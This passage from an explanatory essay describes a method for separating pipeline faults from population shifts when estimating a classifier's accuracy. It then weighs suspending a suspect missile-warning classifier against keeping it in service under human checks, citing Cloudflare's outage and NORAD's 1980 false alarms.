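To recreate a pipeline fault, investigators apply it to the old data at the recorded rate. For example, if the log has no age for 60% of recent customers, they delete the age from 60% of the old entries and fill the gaps as the live software does. To recreate a change in the population, they give more weight to old entries that resemble current customers, judging resemblance only by features that the fault hasn't affected. They then run the unchanged model on the altered data and compare its outputs with the known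 labels.

Let $V(G, M)$ be the model's performance with population $G$ and pipeline condition $M$, and let the subscript "now" mark present conditions. The gain from repairing fault $j$ is

$$\tau_j = V\left(G_{\text{now}},\, M_{\text{now}} \text{ with } j \text{ repaired}\right) - V\left(G_{\text{now}},\, M_{\text{now}}\right)$$

The team tested the method on twelve datasets from a public benchmark and on three others, about music subscriptions, trip durations and loans. The differences between populations came from the real data, but the team added the faults itself, so it knew their true effects. Some faults removed values, some left values out of date, and others changed how the software converted the same source data.

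The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing. It omits trip durations because the model that predicts them outputs a number instead of a class.

| Data | Assume nothing changed | Recreate population only | Recreate faults only | Recreate both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Music subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
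| Loans | 6.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Recreating both gave the best estimates here and in most other comparisons. One exception was performance measured by F1 score on the loan data, where assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error (2.9 points) than recreating both (3.4).

The repair estimates may be more useful in practice. The team tracked the subscription model for twelve weeks, with five added faults. In week 6, a failed lookup affected a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, correcting wrong currency units offered by far the largest gain, yet this repair looked slightly harmful in a test that didn't account for changes in the population. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who left almost doubled for reasons the team didn't establish.

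All this assumes that engineers have already identified the faults. The main experiments supplied a correct list of them. In another test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates improved as the team included more of them, but no experiment supplied a wrong diagnosis. An unrecorded fault stays in the data used for weighting, where its effects look like a change in the population. Weighting also can't represent cases missing from the old data, so it wouldn't help with the first hypersonic glider. All the datasets were tables, not images.

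So the method separates faults from population changes only to the extent that the records already do. It is mainly useful after a diagnosis. For example, if calibration showed that the satellite's detector had lost a tenth of its sensitivity, engineers could dim last year's labeled images by a tenth and measure how many more launches the classifier missed.

### What to do before the cause is known

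An investigation may end with "cannot determine", or take weeks to reach any answer. Meanwhile, someone must decide whether to suspend the classifier or keep it in service with closer checks.

The personnel program has precedents for both. Under the Department of Defense manual's rule on suspected suicidal behavior, a suspension can come before a finding of cause. If someone has confidentially reported a sexual assault, medical staff can advise suspension without telling the certifying official about the assault. The manual also allows limited service before an investigation is finished. A person with a sufficiently recent clearance can receive interim certification during a new background investigation, as long as the other member of any two-person team is fully certified.

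The best argument for suspending a classifier is that engineers who don't know the cause of a fault can't tell which labels it affected. If they knew that one software release had spoiled the images, they could withdraw the labels from that release and trust the rest. Without a diagnosis, any label might be wrong, and the classifier may not report a problem. Cloudflare's older servers, for example, kept returning zeros without reporting any errors.

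Suspending the classifier also has drawbacks, because somebody has to take over its work. At 10,000 heat sources a day, human reviewers would have to judge one every 8.6 seconds around the clock, and they might miss more launches than a slightly degraded classifier would. Many suspensions would also be unnecessary. With the invented probabilities used earlier for a daily flag, the detector would flag about nine days a year, and nothing would be wrong on almost four of them. Worse, a new type of missile could raise the same flag, so automatic suspension might remove the classifier during the first attack with that missile.

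When Cloudflare's newer servers crashed, the classifier was in effect suspended with nothing to take over from it. At 13:05 the company's engineers moved two services back to the older software, which had the same fault but did less damage. Cloudflare has since said it is adding more switches to turn off individual features across its network, which would let it stop a faulty classifier without stopping the traffic.

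In June 1980 NORAD kept its computers running, and after the first false alarm that month programmers added a check to recognize the same error if it recurred. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to President Carter, the check did not immediately identify the error when a similar one occurred on June 6. The comparison with the sensors worked both times, without anyone needing to know what had gone wrong. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report from the following week, mentions interim warning procedures introduced because of the two alarms. That month the Joint Chiefs of Staff also ordered forces not to move in response to computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

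In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a State Department memo written that month, Bartholomew saw no serious risk that such alarms would lead to an attack by mistake, because the computer had only a "burglar alarm function" and no direct part in decisions to retaliate. That is a good reason to keep a doubtful system running when it only alerts people. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a classifier that dismisses heat sources before anyone has looked at them, because each "harmless" label is itself a decision.

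A sensible compromise for the missile classifier would be to keep its alerts but not let it dismiss heat sources on its own. Operators would still see every "launch" label but would need confirmation from another sensor before acting on it. A simpler program, perhaps one with a fixed brightness limit, could examine the same raw frames, and people would review any heat source that it flagged and the classifier labeled harmless. This would only work if the simpler program didn't share the suspected part of the pipeline and flagged few enough sources for people to review.

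Engineers can also restore the last approved software, which is quick and helps locate the fault. If the labels recover, the fault was probably in the software they replaced; otherwise, a fault in the sensor or the environment becomes more likely. The engineers should first save the raw frames and current settings, because the fault may not recur when they try to reproduce it, as NORAD found with its suspected chip. They should also wait before trusting a recovery, because Cloudflare's network recovered several times while the bad list was still in circulation.
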